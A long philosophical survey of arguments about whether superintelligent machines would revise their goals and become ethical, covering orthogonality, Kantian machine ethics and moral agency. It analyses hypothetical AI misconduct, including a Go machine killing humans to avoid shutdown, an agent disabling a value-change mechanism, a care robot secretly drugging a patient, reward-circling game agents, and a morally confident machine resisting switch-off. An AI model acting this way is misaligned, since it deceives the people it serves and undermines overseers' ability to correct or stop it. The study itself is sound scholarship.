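The machine turns everything into clips, although it thinks they probably won't count as paper clips. It would prefer the factory only if it were more than 99.9 per cent sure that unusable clips are worthless. This is the fanaticism problem again, with definitions of a paper clip in place of moral theories. Even a machine that was certain unusable clips are worthless might cover a continent with clips, paper and just enough people to use them.

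### Goals in technical terms

Petersen suspects that his question would not arise for a goal stated in precise technical terms, such as making objects of a given alloy, shape and size, each within a set tolerance. The machine could then pursue its goal without asking what the objects were for.

Totschnig thinks this exception is unnecessary, because technical terms depend on other terms and ultimately on scientific theories. A metre is the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second, so someone who specifies a clip's length in metres relies on a theory of light and time. If physicists abandoned that theory, the machine would have to reinterpret its goal or give it up as meaningless.

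Suppose, for example, that a machine from 1750 had the goal of removing phlogiston from the air of a crowded hall. Chemists of the time believed that burning things gave off phlogiston, but it does not exist. The machine could take the instruction as its makers understood it and conclude that there is nothing to remove. Or it could work out what they would have wanted if they had known modern chemistry, and open the windows. Totschnig compares this choice to the long dispute over how to interpret a political constitution.

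A defender of the finality argument can reply that the goal's wording stays the same. Totschnig answers that nobody can predict how a superhuman machine will come to understand those words, and that for practical purposes its reinterpretation counts as full autonomy. The unpredictability is a good reason to doubt that designers can control a machine by wording its goal carefully. But the claim about autonomy seems too strong. A judge can surprise everyone with her reading of a law and still be bound by it. Similarly, a machine can discover what its goal requires without having chosen the goal.

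A goal that turns out to refer to nothing is a harder case for the finality argument. If a machine's goal is to remove phlogiston, which doesn't exist, every act scores the same by that goal, including adopting a different one. The old goal then gives the machine no reason to resist the change and no basis for choosing a replacement.

### Learning a goal from its makers

Petersen also argues that a machine with a vague goal might become ethical while working out what the goal means. He starts from the regress of standards, which he links to Hume. Any standard by which a machine could learn its final goal seems to be its real final goal. Like Richardson, he would have the machine make its goal more specific until it fits the machine's other goals and beliefs. This kind of coherence can guide the machine's reasoning but is too formal to be a goal itself.

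Coherence extends over time. Petersen illustrates this with the philosopher Sharon Street's version of Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Street's Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified on Tuesday and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen thinks that someone so divided hardly counts as one agent, and that a coherent agent must treat its future selves as partners.

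Software, though, has no sharp line between a future self and a descendant, since a program can copy, split or rewrite itself. A paper-clip machine would therefore treat all its successors as continuing one project. Petersen argues that it would also look backwards and see that its human designers had directed it towards their goals, just as it directs its successors towards its own. Their reasons for wanting paper clips would then be relevant to what its goal was. Even if its designer were a mad scientist taking revenge on the boss of an office supply store, her goals would be continuous with those of other people. The machine would eventually look for a goal that was coherent with everyone's, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

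The argument is weakest where it extends from a machine's successors back to its makers. A paper-clip machine has reason to protect its successors because they will make clips, but respecting its makers' purposes produces no extra clips. Petersen answers that the machine is still learning what its goal is, so its makers' intentions are evidence about that goal. This works only if the machine wants to get its goal right by a standard that includes those intentions. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, and says that a machine whose goal was simple enough to need no learning would still mean serious trouble.

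### Whether the goal is worth pursuing

Totschnig concedes that his argument about meaning relies on a speculative judgement of how far a machine's understanding would shift, but he considers his argument about validity incontrovertible. A general intelligence, he says, would understand what goals are, and so would know that a goal has force only if it serves some value or principle. When people gave the machine a goal, it would therefore ask what the goal was for, and adopt it only if it appeared valid by the values the machine recognised.

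The goal a general intelligence would adopt depends on where values come from, which philosophers have not settled. Totschnig considers the objective world and the machine's own reason, evolution and will as possible sources, and he expects the machine to change its original goal whichever is correct. In an earlier paper, from 2019, he allowed that a machine whose values came from its evolution might end up with values quite unlike human ones. If all value is arbitrary, the machine might pick a goal arbitrarily or do nothing.

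He therefore concludes that people need not fear a machine that makes paper clips forever, but also cannot hope for a superhuman machine that stays under their control.

### The missing premise about motivation

Totschnig's argument about validity has four steps:

1. A general intelligence understands what a goal is.
2. It therefore knows that a goal is valid only if it serves some value.
3. It can work out whether the goal it was given serves a value that it recognises.
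4. It will therefore adopt only a goal that it considers valid.

The first three steps are about what the machine knows, and the fourth is about what it does. To get from the third to the fourth, Totschnig needs the further premise that if a machine judges that its goal has no justification, it will stop pursuing the goal for that reason. He does not argue for this premise separately.

The flood robot shows why he needs it. Suppose its value function, V, counts its owner as three people, and the robot concludes after much reading that nothing justifies this. The expected-value formula uses the robot's beliefs about what will happen, but not its beliefs about whether V is justified. Saving the owner still scores 3.0 and trying to save the five still scores 2.5, so the robot saves the owner, even though it can explain that it has no good reason to.

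The gap is easy to miss because "recognises" can mean two things. If it means caring about a value, the machine will naturally act on the values it recognises, but the number of paper clips might be the only thing it cares about. It can also mean believing that a value is correct. A value recognised in this sense may well condemn making paper clips for ever, but the machine won't necessarily act on it.

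Totschnig could point out that people change their lives when they change their view of what is valuable. But most people already want to live in a way that makes sense to them, so a new view can motivate them to change. One could argue that any sufficiently intelligent machine would want the same. Alternatively, an engineer could build that desire into the machine.

### Whether intelligence includes moral reflection

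The philosopher Peter Singer writes that if beings with highly developed powers of reasoning are better able to take an impartial point of view, there is some reason to believe that superintelligent beings will do the most good they can, even if nobody makes a special effort to bring this about. This depends on whether better reasoning does make beings more able to be impartial, and a machine that is able to take an impartial view might still not act on it.

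Müller and Cannon argued in 2021 that people who warn of catastrophe from AI use the word "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct the warning as an argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think the first premise is about general intelligence, which matches or exceeds human abilities in every relevant area. The second is true only of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one has. A machine with general intelligence could also reason about ethics, so it could ask whether its goal was good.

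Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go. According to those who warn of catastrophe, it might think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and decide to kill all humans. Yet they never suppose that it might also think that killing everyone would be bad, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to assume that the machine can have the first set of thoughts but not the second.

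Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine can consider all these thoughts but may not accept them. Greater intelligence makes a machine less likely to accept a false statement, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means fewer wins at Go, then killing everyone without affecting the number of wins is not bad, and the machine is right to reject the thought that it is. If "bad" means something independent of its goal, such as more breaches of the Ten Commandments, the machine can agree that killing everyone is bad and still pursue its goal.

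Häggström also doubts that any part of intelligence is non-instrumental, because all of it can serve some goal. He thinks a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, and sometimes would, but would rarely revise it, as the finality argument implies. Müller and Cannon are right that moral reasoning is part of general intelligence. However, they need the machine to act on its moral conclusions, and Häggström's Go player can reach all the same conclusions without acting on them.

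Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, extends this reply to a suggestion by the philosopher Peter Railton, who cites research on cognitive deficits in psychopaths. Railton thinks that learning to respond to moral considerations may be closely connected to learning to respond to evidence in general, so engineers might find it hard to remove the first ability from a highly intelligent system without damaging the second. Dung accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence would be the best moral reasoner and would write excellent papers on ethics, but replies that it could still lack any wish to do what those papers recommended.

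People reflect on their final goals and change them, so Dung needs to explain why machines would not. One possible explanation is that people's truly final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. Another is that training may fix a machine's goals independently of its reasoning. In reinforcement learning, engineers can train a system to be excellent at collecting almost any reward, even a pointless one, and some game-playing programs have circled indefinitely because doing so earned points. The second explanation is more convincing, since many people have put a cause above their need for food. But Dung leaves open whether training on just any reward could teach a machine to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks.

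### Moral realism and internalism

If there are moral truths, a superintelligence might discover them, but it would still need a reason to care. Moral internalism seems to provide one. Dung states its strong form as the claim that anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Externalists think a person can judge an act wrong and have no motivation to avoid it.

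Häggström's "Moral Realism Tall Order" combines three claims: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent that knows them is compelled to act on them. If all three hold, a superintelligent machine built to make paper clips will probably give up that goal, unless morality turns out to favour it. This would supply the premise Totschnig needs, at least if values are objective.

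In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 per cent internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real share is probably lower. Many internalists hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate only people who are, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might not meet that condition.

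Dung argues that even strong internalism would not make a superintelligence safe. The standard argument against internalism concerns amoralists, people who understand morality very well in theory and are unmoved by it. Internalists don't usually deny that a professor of ethics could be like this, but they say she doesn't *genuinely* judge that she ought to keep her promises and uses "ought" only to report what other people call obligatory. They would likewise allow for a machine that says killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paper clips, but deny that it was making a sincere moral judgement.

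A defender of the Tall Order could answer that a machine which cannot make genuine moral judgements lacks something that people have, so it isn't superintelligent. This would make it true by definition that every superintelligence is moral, but a machine that excelled at everything else would be just as dangerous if we didn't call it superintelligent. To rule out such a machine, one would have to show that no machine could become so capable without acquiring moral motivation. Internalism doesn't show this, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement.

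Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but gives it some probability. He admits that his defence of finality is partly circular. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paper-clip machine couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal, he replied that a machine which switched could never have had the goal of maximising paper clips. In saying this, he assumed that a stable final goal is possible, which would be false if the Tall Order were true. So he concludes that the Tall Order makes catastrophe less likely but doesn't remove the risk.

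He also describes a position between the extremes, which Armstrong's comments suggested to him. According to the orthogonality thesis, a machine that reflects on its goal could settle on almost any goal, while according to the Tall Order, it could settle only on the true morality. There might instead be a moderate number of goals it could settle on, some good for people and some terrible. Designers then couldn't make just any goal last, but they could try to start the machine with one that reflection would turn into a good one.

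### A machine built to rewrite its values

In his December 2023 post *Free agents*, Campolo, an independent researcher with a background in mathematics, proposes a design for a machine that revises its own values. He objects to giving a machine a fixed quantity to maximise, because even perfect obedience to "do not harm any human" would rest on the designer's understanding of good and bad. His machine would develop its own understanding of good and bad. "Free" here means free in thought, so even a chatbot allowed to answer only yes or no could be a free agent.

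The agent first builds a world model by acting and observing. Campolo pictures the model as a diagram in which each point is a state of the world and each arrow is an action leading from one state to another. Each state has a number for how desirable it is, and the agent tends to move towards states with higher numbers. The designer sets these numbers at the start, much as evolution made some experiences feel good to people and others bad.

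The agent also has mental actions, which let it copy information into a private workspace and change, store and compare it there. It learns by trial and error which sequences of these actions are useful, and these sequences make up its reasoning. Sometimes it stops acting on the world and only reasons, which can change the numbers attached to states as well as how it tries to reach a state with a high number.

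The care robot whose patient refuses her drug might start with its designer's values of 10 for "treated but deceived" and 4 for "untreated for now but informed", so it would hide the drug in her food. After learning more about what deception does to people, it might lower the 10 to 2, and it would then try to persuade her instead.

Campolo doesn't guarantee that reasoning will lead to morality. In a very simple environment, the agent might never learn to reason, because reasoning would bring no advantage. In the real world, he expects it to notice that it could have acted differently and to ask which goals matter, as people do. He suggests that engineers encourage this by showing the agent its own behaviour and exposing it to writing on ethics.

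Campolo's design includes a physical mechanism that links what a robot believes to be valuable to what it does. Totschnig leaves out the premise that such a link exists. Campolo imagines a robot programmed with rules for action and separate rules for forming beliefs about what is valuable. If it ever sees yellow, it comes to believe that yellow is the most important colour. At first it goes on wearing red shoes, because its rules for action don't take the belief into account. Then the mechanism detects the conflict, makes the robot choose yellow shoes and overwrites the old rule. A free agent would form its beliefs about value through learned reasoning instead of a silly rule about yellow, but it would still need some such link to act on them.

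One of Campolo's solutions to this gap is to assume that beliefs about value cause the agent to update its evaluation. Another is to build in the mechanism, although he concedes that the agent would then not be completely free. He thinks the agent would have no incentive to remove the mechanism unless it conflicted strongly with the agent's initial evaluation. But a change of values will often conflict with the evaluation it replaces. An agent that foresaw the change and judged it by its current evaluation, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent does, would try to disable the mechanism. So Campolo's design works best if the agent doesn't use its current values to judge changes to those values.

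A reader of *Free agents* was puzzled that neither the diagram nor the numbers allow for uncertainty or alternative hypotheses. A robot with a single number for "treated but deceived" can't record that it is 60 per cent sure deception is wrong. Campolo expects the agent to learn to reason under uncertainty and then apply this to its values, but the model doesn't show how. In a note he added in 2025, he says the ideas are still relevant but the model leaves many details underspecified.

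He also describes how people could turn a language model into something like a free agent. They tell the model which quantity its training minimised and ask which quantity would have made its answers more moral. Then they train a new model to minimise that quantity, and repeat. The model's reasoning changes what its successor aims at, but the motivation comes from the people, who asked for a more moral model and did the retraining.

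### Campolo's claim about conscious agents

In August 2025 Campolo published three more posts. Two short ones argue for AI that can reason independently about morality. The third and longest defends a much bolder claim, that any conscious agent with enough knowledge acts morally. He argues that an agent that can feel good and bad learns to reason because accurate beliefs generally help it get what it wants, and that it knows from experience what suffering is like.

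He asks the reader to imagine two buttons, one that would prevent a great deal of suffering in her own future and another that would do the same for a stranger. If she didn't press the second, she would feel no guilt or empathy and face no punishment. He hopes that she would press both, and he infers that reasoning, rather than a peculiarly human emotion, leads her to care about the stranger. He answers an agent that thinks nothing matters by arguing that even a small chance that suffering matters should decide what it does, which follows the logic of expected choiceworthiness.

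The button example is weaker than it looks, because taking away a reader's pang of empathy at the moment of choice doesn't take away the concern for others that years of empathy and upbringing have given her. The answer to the nihilist works only for an agent that already wants to do whatever may matter. A conscious agent that wanted only paper clips could agree with the calculation and ignore it. Campolo says he is not extremely confident in his claim, and he allows that there could be an unconscious machine that simply chose whatever produced the most postage stamps.

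Unlike most arguments on the subject, Campolo's can be tested. He would count it as evidence for his view if an AI built without moral instructions began to act morally as it learned, and as evidence against it if many different AIs built this way never did. The test is hard to run on systems that learn from human writing, which is full of moral instruction. In a post from April 2026, Campolo acknowledges that any artificial agent will in practice take on some human biases from its designers and training data, and that these make it more likely to conclude that reducing suffering is better than causing it.

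## The Kantian view that autonomy means acting on reasons valid for everyone

Totschnig's argument needs the further premise that a machine which finds no justification for its goal will stop pursuing it. Philosophers who follow Kant try to derive this premise from the concept of action. On their view, if an agent's reasons are incoherent, what it does is mere behaviour, like a hiccup, and not action. Hooker and Kim (2019) apply this view to AI in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* and conclude that a truly autonomous machine must be ethical.

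Hooker and Kim reject the engineers' sense of autonomy as independence from human control. They think an autonomous choice needs a rational basis. A child who insists that 2 + 2 is 5, and calls this his autonomous choice, has misunderstood the word. They think a student who calls it his autonomous choice to approve of harming the innocent is confused in the same way.

### From reasons to duties

The argument has four steps:

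1. Behaviour is an autonomous action only if the agent's reasons can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent.
4. An autonomous action therefore cannot breach ethical principles.

The first step assumes that one piece of behaviour can have two explanations. When a mosquito bites, biology explains everything, and nobody supposes that the mosquito thought it over. When a person holds her breath to stop a hiccup, her behaviour has physical causes too, but she can also give her reasons, which need not be good ones. Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, an earlier draft that he wrote alone, describes a household robot that leaves the dishes unwashed. When its owner asks why, it answers that its joints are rusting and that its mechanic advised it to avoid water.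 Hooker thinks the owner can treat the robot as an agent if it can routinely explain itself like this, even if she could have predicted its behaviour from its program. (Some philosophers deny that any machine has reasons.)

The third step needs the most defence. Hooker and Kim start from the universality of reason, the idea that whether a reason justifies an act cannot depend on who has the reason. If a robot lies because lying is convenient, it must accept that anyone may lie when it is convenient. From this they derive their generalisation principle, which requires an agent to be able to believe rationally that its reasons for an act are consistent with everyone who has those reasons acting the same way. The convenient lie fails this test because if everyone told such lies, nobody would believe them, and the robot's lie would not deceive anyone.

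Some lies pass the test, however. In one of Hooker and Kim's examples, office workers in Amsterdam tell the Nazi police that they don't know where Anne Frank's family is, although the family is hiding in the building. They lie to avoid revealing the hiding place. If everyone with that reason lied, the police might stop believing such answers, but they still wouldn't learn where the family was.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, write the principle in notation from modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity:

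◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

C stands for the reasons and A for the act, and C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x) means that agent *x* takes those reasons to justify the act. P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "agent *a* can rationally believe that". So the act passes the test if *a* can rationally believe that everyone could adopt the same plan while *a* still had its reasons and acted on them. If a man steals a watch because he wants it and can get away with it, his act fails the test, because if everyone did the same, shops would improve their security and he couldn't get away with it.

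How shops would react is a question of fact that a machine could answer from data. Kim and colleagues want machine learning to supply only such facts, because a machine that learned its principles from people's behaviour would pick up their prejudices too.

An agent could cheat the test by describing its reasons too narrowly. In Hooker and Kim's example, the designer of a self-driving ambulance wants it to use its siren on ordinary trips to save time, and writes a separate instruction for each route and hour. Each instruction passes, because it applies too rarely to affect other drivers. But the real reason in every case is to move patients faster, and if all ambulances used sirens for that, drivers would ignore them. The designer therefore has to test the reason in its most general form.

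### Respecting other agents' plans

Hooker and Kim treat a decision as an action plan, a conditional such as "if I want to catch the bus and no cars are coming, I will cross the street". Their second principle forbids an agent to choose a plan if it is rationally bound to believe that the plan will interfere with another agent's plan. If a robot overrides its owner's plan for some reason, the owner could have the same reason to override the robot's plan, so the robot has endorsed having its own plans overridden. This is a contradiction, because the robot has in effect decided not to do what it decides to do.

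Because plans are conditional, the principle permits some use of force. A robot may drag its owner out of the path of a car she hasn't seen, since she planned to cross only if no car was coming. It may also operate on a patient who has given informed consent. It may grab the arm of someone stealing a phone, because Hooker and Kim do not count an unethical plan as an exercise of agency. But it may not lock its owner in a closet to stop her from cheating on her taxes, since that would also prevent her from doing many innocent things.

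### Maximising within limits

Hooker's draft also derives a duty to promote welfare. If someone pursues happiness for its own sake, she must regard anyone's happiness as valuable, because a reason cannot depend on whose happiness it is. Valuing happiness includes doing what one can to bring it about, so she must also promote other people's happiness, within the limits of her other duties.

Kim and colleagues turn this into a third principle. Leaving out the part about rational belief, an act A under conditions C must satisfy

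u(C, A) ≥ u(C, A′) for every available act A′ that passes the other two tests

where u is the expected utility for everyone affected. The machine first discards the acts that fail either test and then does the best of those that remain.

The case of the care robot whose patient refuses her drug shows all three principles at work. Besides hiding the drug or persuading her, the robot could report the refusal to the nurses, an option that Hooker and Kim discuss for a robot in a nursing home. Suppose the acts have these utilities:

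| Act | Could everyone with this reason do it? | Does it interfere with her plans? | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the drug | No, since patients would stop trusting their food | Yes, since she plans not to take it | 10 |
| Report the refusal | Yes | Not usually | 6 |
| Keep persuading | Yes | No | 4 |

A machine that only maximised utility would hide the drug. One that followed all three principles would rule this out and report the refusal. The patient might want to keep her refusal secret, but Hooker and Kim call this a desire, not an action plan, and the principle does not require the robot to grant every desire. But if she becomes disoriented without the drug, the nurses confine disoriented patients, and she has a coherent plan to go out anyway, reporting would interfere with that plan. The robot would then have to keep trying to persuade her to take the drug, unless she had agreed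 when she entered the home that the staff would hear of such refusals.

Raising the utility of hiding the drug to 10,000 would change nothing, because the machine compares utilities only among acts that pass the other tests. The same restriction would also protect the healthy patient from the surgeon who wants his organs, however many people the organs could save.

### How much coherence can prove

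Hooker expects a truly autonomous machine not to reprogram itself to escape ethics, because doing so would be unethical. This reassurance depends heavily on his definition of autonomy. A machine that took over a city for incoherent reasons would not count as autonomous, but it would do just as much harm. Hooker and Kim accept that a machine can be independent without being autonomous in their sense, and they don't claim to offer an engineering solution. Their argument gives designers a goal, but it doesn't predict how intelligent machines will behave.

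It is also doubtful that coherence requires an agent to respect others' plans. Suppose a paper-clip machine overrides people's plans whenever this will produce more clips. By Hooker and Kim's reasoning, it thereby endorses having its own plans overridden. The machine could accept this, since its goal would favor letting a rival dismantle it if the rival could then make more clips. The argument works against a selfish agent that makes an exception of itself, but this machine's goal is impartial. The argument for promoting welfare has a similar gap. Someone who values happiness may have to promote everyone's happiness, but by the same reasoning a machine that values only paper clips would have to help everyone make paper clips.

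McDonald (2022) objects in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative* that the autonomy principle is too strict. If two guests at a party both plan to eat the last slice of brie, the one who gets there first thwarts the other's plan but does nothing wrong. Kim and colleagues could answer that the slower guest presumably planned to eat the brie only if some was left. This is a good answer, but it makes the principle depend heavily on how plans are worded. If a designer could add "unless somebody stops me" to everyone's plans, the robot could interfere with almost anything without violating the principle.

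McDonald also thinks the three principles together permit too much. He imagines buyers of self-driving cars who agree that the doors will stay locked unless the driver is doing whatever most benefits the greatest number of people. The buyers have consented, everyone could sign such a contract, and it maximises utility. Yet holding drivers to the agreement seems wrong, because it uses them merely as a means. McDonald would therefore give more weight to Kant's Formula of Humanity, which forbids treating any person, oneself included, merely as a means. But he doubts that a machine could apply it without moral insight into what a person is.

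The autonomy test also doesn't account for how likely the harm is. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car while another car follows close behind. If the driver doesn't brake, the pedestrian will certainly be hurt. Braking might cause a crash, but the person behind could still escape unharmed, so only braking passes the test. Now suppose the car behind carries four people, each with a 0.9 chance of dying if the driver brakes. The expected number of deaths is 3.6 from braking and at most 1 from not braking. The test still requires the driver to brake, so the machine never compares the utilities of the two acts.

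Taken literally, the test may leave the robot in the flood with nothing it is allowed to do. If nobody else can reach the three houses, the robot cannot rationally believe that the people it leaves behind will carry out their plans, whichever house it chooses. One could reply that the water interferes with those plans and the robot doesn't, but the test would then need a further distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it, because its formula requires only that the robot's act and the other person's act be possible together.

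### Reasoning about ends as well as means

In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) reach a related conclusion without relying on Kant's account of action. They argue that designers cannot align machines with moral values while thinking of machine rationality only as skill in choosing means. They want machines that also reason about which ends are good.

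They argue mainly against the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a machine optimises an objective that people specify. He argues that people can rarely specify an objective precisely enough to avoid harmful surprises. He proposes a machine that tries to find out what people want and stays uncertain about it. That uncertainty gives it a reason to ask before it acts and to let people switch it off.

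Wright and Sparks think this is progress but does not go far enough, since people sometimes want things that are pointless or bad. They want the machine to respond to normative reasons, which are considerations that actually count for or against pursuing an end. They also say that a machine that doesn't do what there is good reason to do isn't really intelligent. As with Dung's superintelligence, refusing to call such a machine intelligent would not make it less dangerous.

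The proposal works better as advice to designers, but it may weaken the safeguard that Russell wanted. When people try to switch a machine off, they give it excellent evidence if it is unsure what they want, but weaker evidence if it is unsure what is good, because people can be wrong about what is good. A machine that had become confident in its own moral judgement would have less reason to let them switch it off.

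### Building a Kantian machine

Engineers could also try to program Kant's main principle, the categorical imperative, directly. Its universal-law version tells people to act only on maxims (personal rules of action) that they could will everyone to follow. In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Powers (2006) considers three views of how a machine might apply it.

On the simplest view, the machine turns a maxim into a rule for everyone, adds the facts, and checks whether a contradiction follows. *Deontological Machine Ethics* warns that this test might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims. For example, "Hide drugs in patients' food" produces no contradiction unless one of the added facts is that patients who expect this will stop trusting their food.

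The second view adds commonsense generalisations of this kind. These have exceptions, so the machine needs a nonmonotonic logic, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. McDonald reports that Powers finds the same difficulty in Kant's own reasoning. Kant condemns suicide for one's own good by assuming that the purpose of self-love is to further life, but even he might allow someone to die to save people she loves. It is unclear how to state a principle with such exceptions in a form that a machine can compute with.

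On the third view, moral deliberation follows a logic like that of belief revision. The machine could fit a new maxim in with those it already accepts, giving some up if they conflict. This resembles Richardson's way of choosing ends, and here too the result would depend on what the machine accepted at the start.

McDonald also takes from Powers the point that the universal-law test, understood as a constraint, only forbids acts. But if every alternative to an act fails the test, that act becomes obligatory, as braking did for the driver. When several acts pass, Kim and colleagues' machine can use the utilitarian principle to choose among them.

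In 2009 the philosopher Ryan Tonkens objected that people who build ethical theories into machines never ask whether those theories permit building such machines. He argued that building a Kantian machine would violate Kantian ethics. A Kantian moral agent must be rational and free, so engineers who succeeded in building one would have created a free, rational being to serve their own purposes, and Kant forbids using such a being merely as a means.

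*What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* argues that people can morally want only a robot that simulates moral behaviour, not one that is genuinely moral. For Kant, the moral law appears as an "ought" only to a being that could break it, so a genuinely moral robot would have to be capable of immoral behaviour.

Defenders of Kantian machines deny that creating an agent is itself wrong. In his draft, Hooker partly agrees with them. He thinks designers can give a machine goals without compromising its autonomy, because nature and society also give people goals, and the machine would still act on coherent reasons. Its owners would owe it respect, and could not throw it away just because they wanted a newer model. This is a fair reply to the complaint about implanted goals, but a weaker one to the complaint about purpose, since a company that sells autonomous robots as servants has created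 them to be used.

In *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*, Benossi and Bernecker argue that robots cannot meet Kant's standards for moral agency. They also think people may deliberately prevent robots from becoming moral persons, because this intention is compatible with respect for human life and its rational nature. Engineers could then use Kantian principles to filter a machine's acts without trying to create a Kantian agent. Hooker and Kim allow something similar for machines that are not yet autonomous, by applying the principles to the human designer. This avoids Tonkens's objection, but the machine follows a law someone else gave it.

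### Restating Kantian duties as maximising

Some philosophers argue that a flexible enough value function can turn any plausible moral theory into a maximising one. If they are right, the Kantian machine is also a maximiser.

We can describe each outcome so that it includes the act that led to it, then give a value of 1 to the outcome of every act the theory permits and 0 to all the others. The acts with the highest value are exactly the ones the theory permits. To copy Kim and colleagues' robot, we keep the utilities in the table but assign −1,000 to any outcome in which the robot has deceived the patient or interfered with her plans. Reporting the refusal, at 6, then has the highest value.

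As with the surgeon's ranking, the value function has to depend on which robot is acting. If every robot's deceptions counted, a robot would hide one drug to stop five other robots from hiding theirs, which the original theory forbids. The function must also give special weight to the present, or the robot would deceive someone today to avoid deceiving five people next week.

In 2011 the philosopher Campbell Brown argued that not every theory can be restated in this way, provided that consequentialism has a definite meaning. He breaks the idea that a consequentialist maximises the good into three conditions. The first, agent neutrality, requires the same ranking of outcomes for everyone, so each robot cannot have a separate function. The second rules out moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong. A theory that rejected all the robot's options in the flood would violate this condition,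 because at least one option in any finite list comes top.

Brown calls the third condition dominance. Roughly, it requires a theory's verdicts about different choices to fit a single ranking. Suppose a theory says that a bystander need not risk her life by entering a burning house, but that if she goes in and can save two children as easily as one, she must save both. When only one child is inside, she may stay out or save the child, so the two options must tie for best. When two are inside, she may still stay out but may not save only one, so staying out and saving one cannot tie.

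A defender of the construction can count "saving one child and leaving another she could have saved" as a different outcome from "saving the only child". The value function would then depend on what else the bystander could have done, as well as on who is acting and when. Each addition lets the construction cover more theories, but also makes it less informative to say that they all maximise something.

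Even a successful restatement can differ from the original theory about what to do when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that reporting the refusal will lead the nurses to interfere with the patient's plans. With a penalty of −1,000, reporting has an expected value of 0.98 × 6 − 0.02 × 1,000, or about −14, so the robot keeps trying to persuade her. With a penalty of −50, the expected value is about 4.9, so the robot reports. Kim and colleagues' test also permits reporting, since the robot can rationally believe that no interference will follow. But their theory provides no number for the penalty, because it never weighs violations against benefits. An infinite penalty wouldn't help, since nearly every act carries a tiny risk of interference and all such acts would tie at minus infinity.

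A designer could penalize the robot for failing the test instead of for the harm. The robot would then choose as Kim and colleagues want, but the value function would only record the test's results, so it could not explain why an act is wrong. For Hooker and Kim, hiding the drug is wrong because the robot's reason for doing so could not hold for everyone. In the restated theory, hiding the drug is wrong because its outcome has a low value, but that value is low only because hiding the drug is wrong.

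This difference in explanation can matter in a case the designer did not foresee. Suppose another patient hates the taste of her pills and asks the robot to slip them into her jam without telling her when. A robot whose value function penalises hidden drugs will refuse. A robot that can apply the test will notice that she has agreed to the plan, and that patients who ask for this would still trust their food if every carer did the same.

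## Whether a machine that follows a built-in rule can be a moral agent

Suppose the care robot refuses to hide a drug in a patient's food because its designers gave hidden drugs a value of −1,000. The refusal may well be right, but many critics of machine morality would say that a machine that maximises a value function somebody else wrote is carrying out that person's moral judgement rather than making its own.

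A robot that follows a built-in rule could choose correctly every time and still not be a moral agent, just as a calculator can get every sum right without understanding arithmetic. The question of moral agency matters partly because, if a robot cannot answer for a death it causes, people have to. It also affects what engineers can hope to build. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine that was both generally intelligent and good would have to make its own moral judgements.

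Critics give four different reasons for denying that a machine that follows a built-in rule can be a moral agent: the rule comes from outside the machine, the machine does not act for moral reasons, it feels nothing, and it cannot answer for what it does. If a machine wrote its own value function but felt nothing, the first reason would not apply to it, but the third still would.

### A rule that somebody else chose

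The argument from outside origin has four premises:

1. A moral agent acts on its own moral judgement.
2. A maximising machine's choices follow from its value function and its estimates of what will happen.
3. The estimates concern facts, so all the moral judgement is in the value function.
4. The designers chose the value function, and the machine cannot revise it.

The moral judgement in each choice therefore belongs to the designers. When the flood robot saves its owner because the owner counts as three people, the company that sold it made that decision months earlier. In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, Bellaby (2021) similarly concludes that autonomous weapons are not full ethical agents because their coding restricts them.

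Nothing in this argument depends on maximising. A robot that consults Asimov's laws, or runs Hooker and Kim's tests, also applies standards that somebody else installed. Maximisers do have a particular problem with the second half of premise 4, though. According to the finality argument, a maximiser keeps its value function unless that function recommends a change, whereas a machine with several ends could use some of them to criticise the others. (Dennis, as we saw, doubts that a fixed function rules out autonomy if it is as complex as serving humanity.)

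The obvious reply is that people do not choose their starting values either, but get them from their genes, parents and schools. In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson argued that to be truly responsible for what she does, a person must be responsible for the character that led her to do it. She would have to have chosen that character using principles she had also chosen, and so on without end. Strawson concluded that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything. Most people reject this conclusion, and the natural way to do so is to deny that a moral agent must have chosen its starting values. In that case, a machine need not have chosen its starting values to be a moral agent either.

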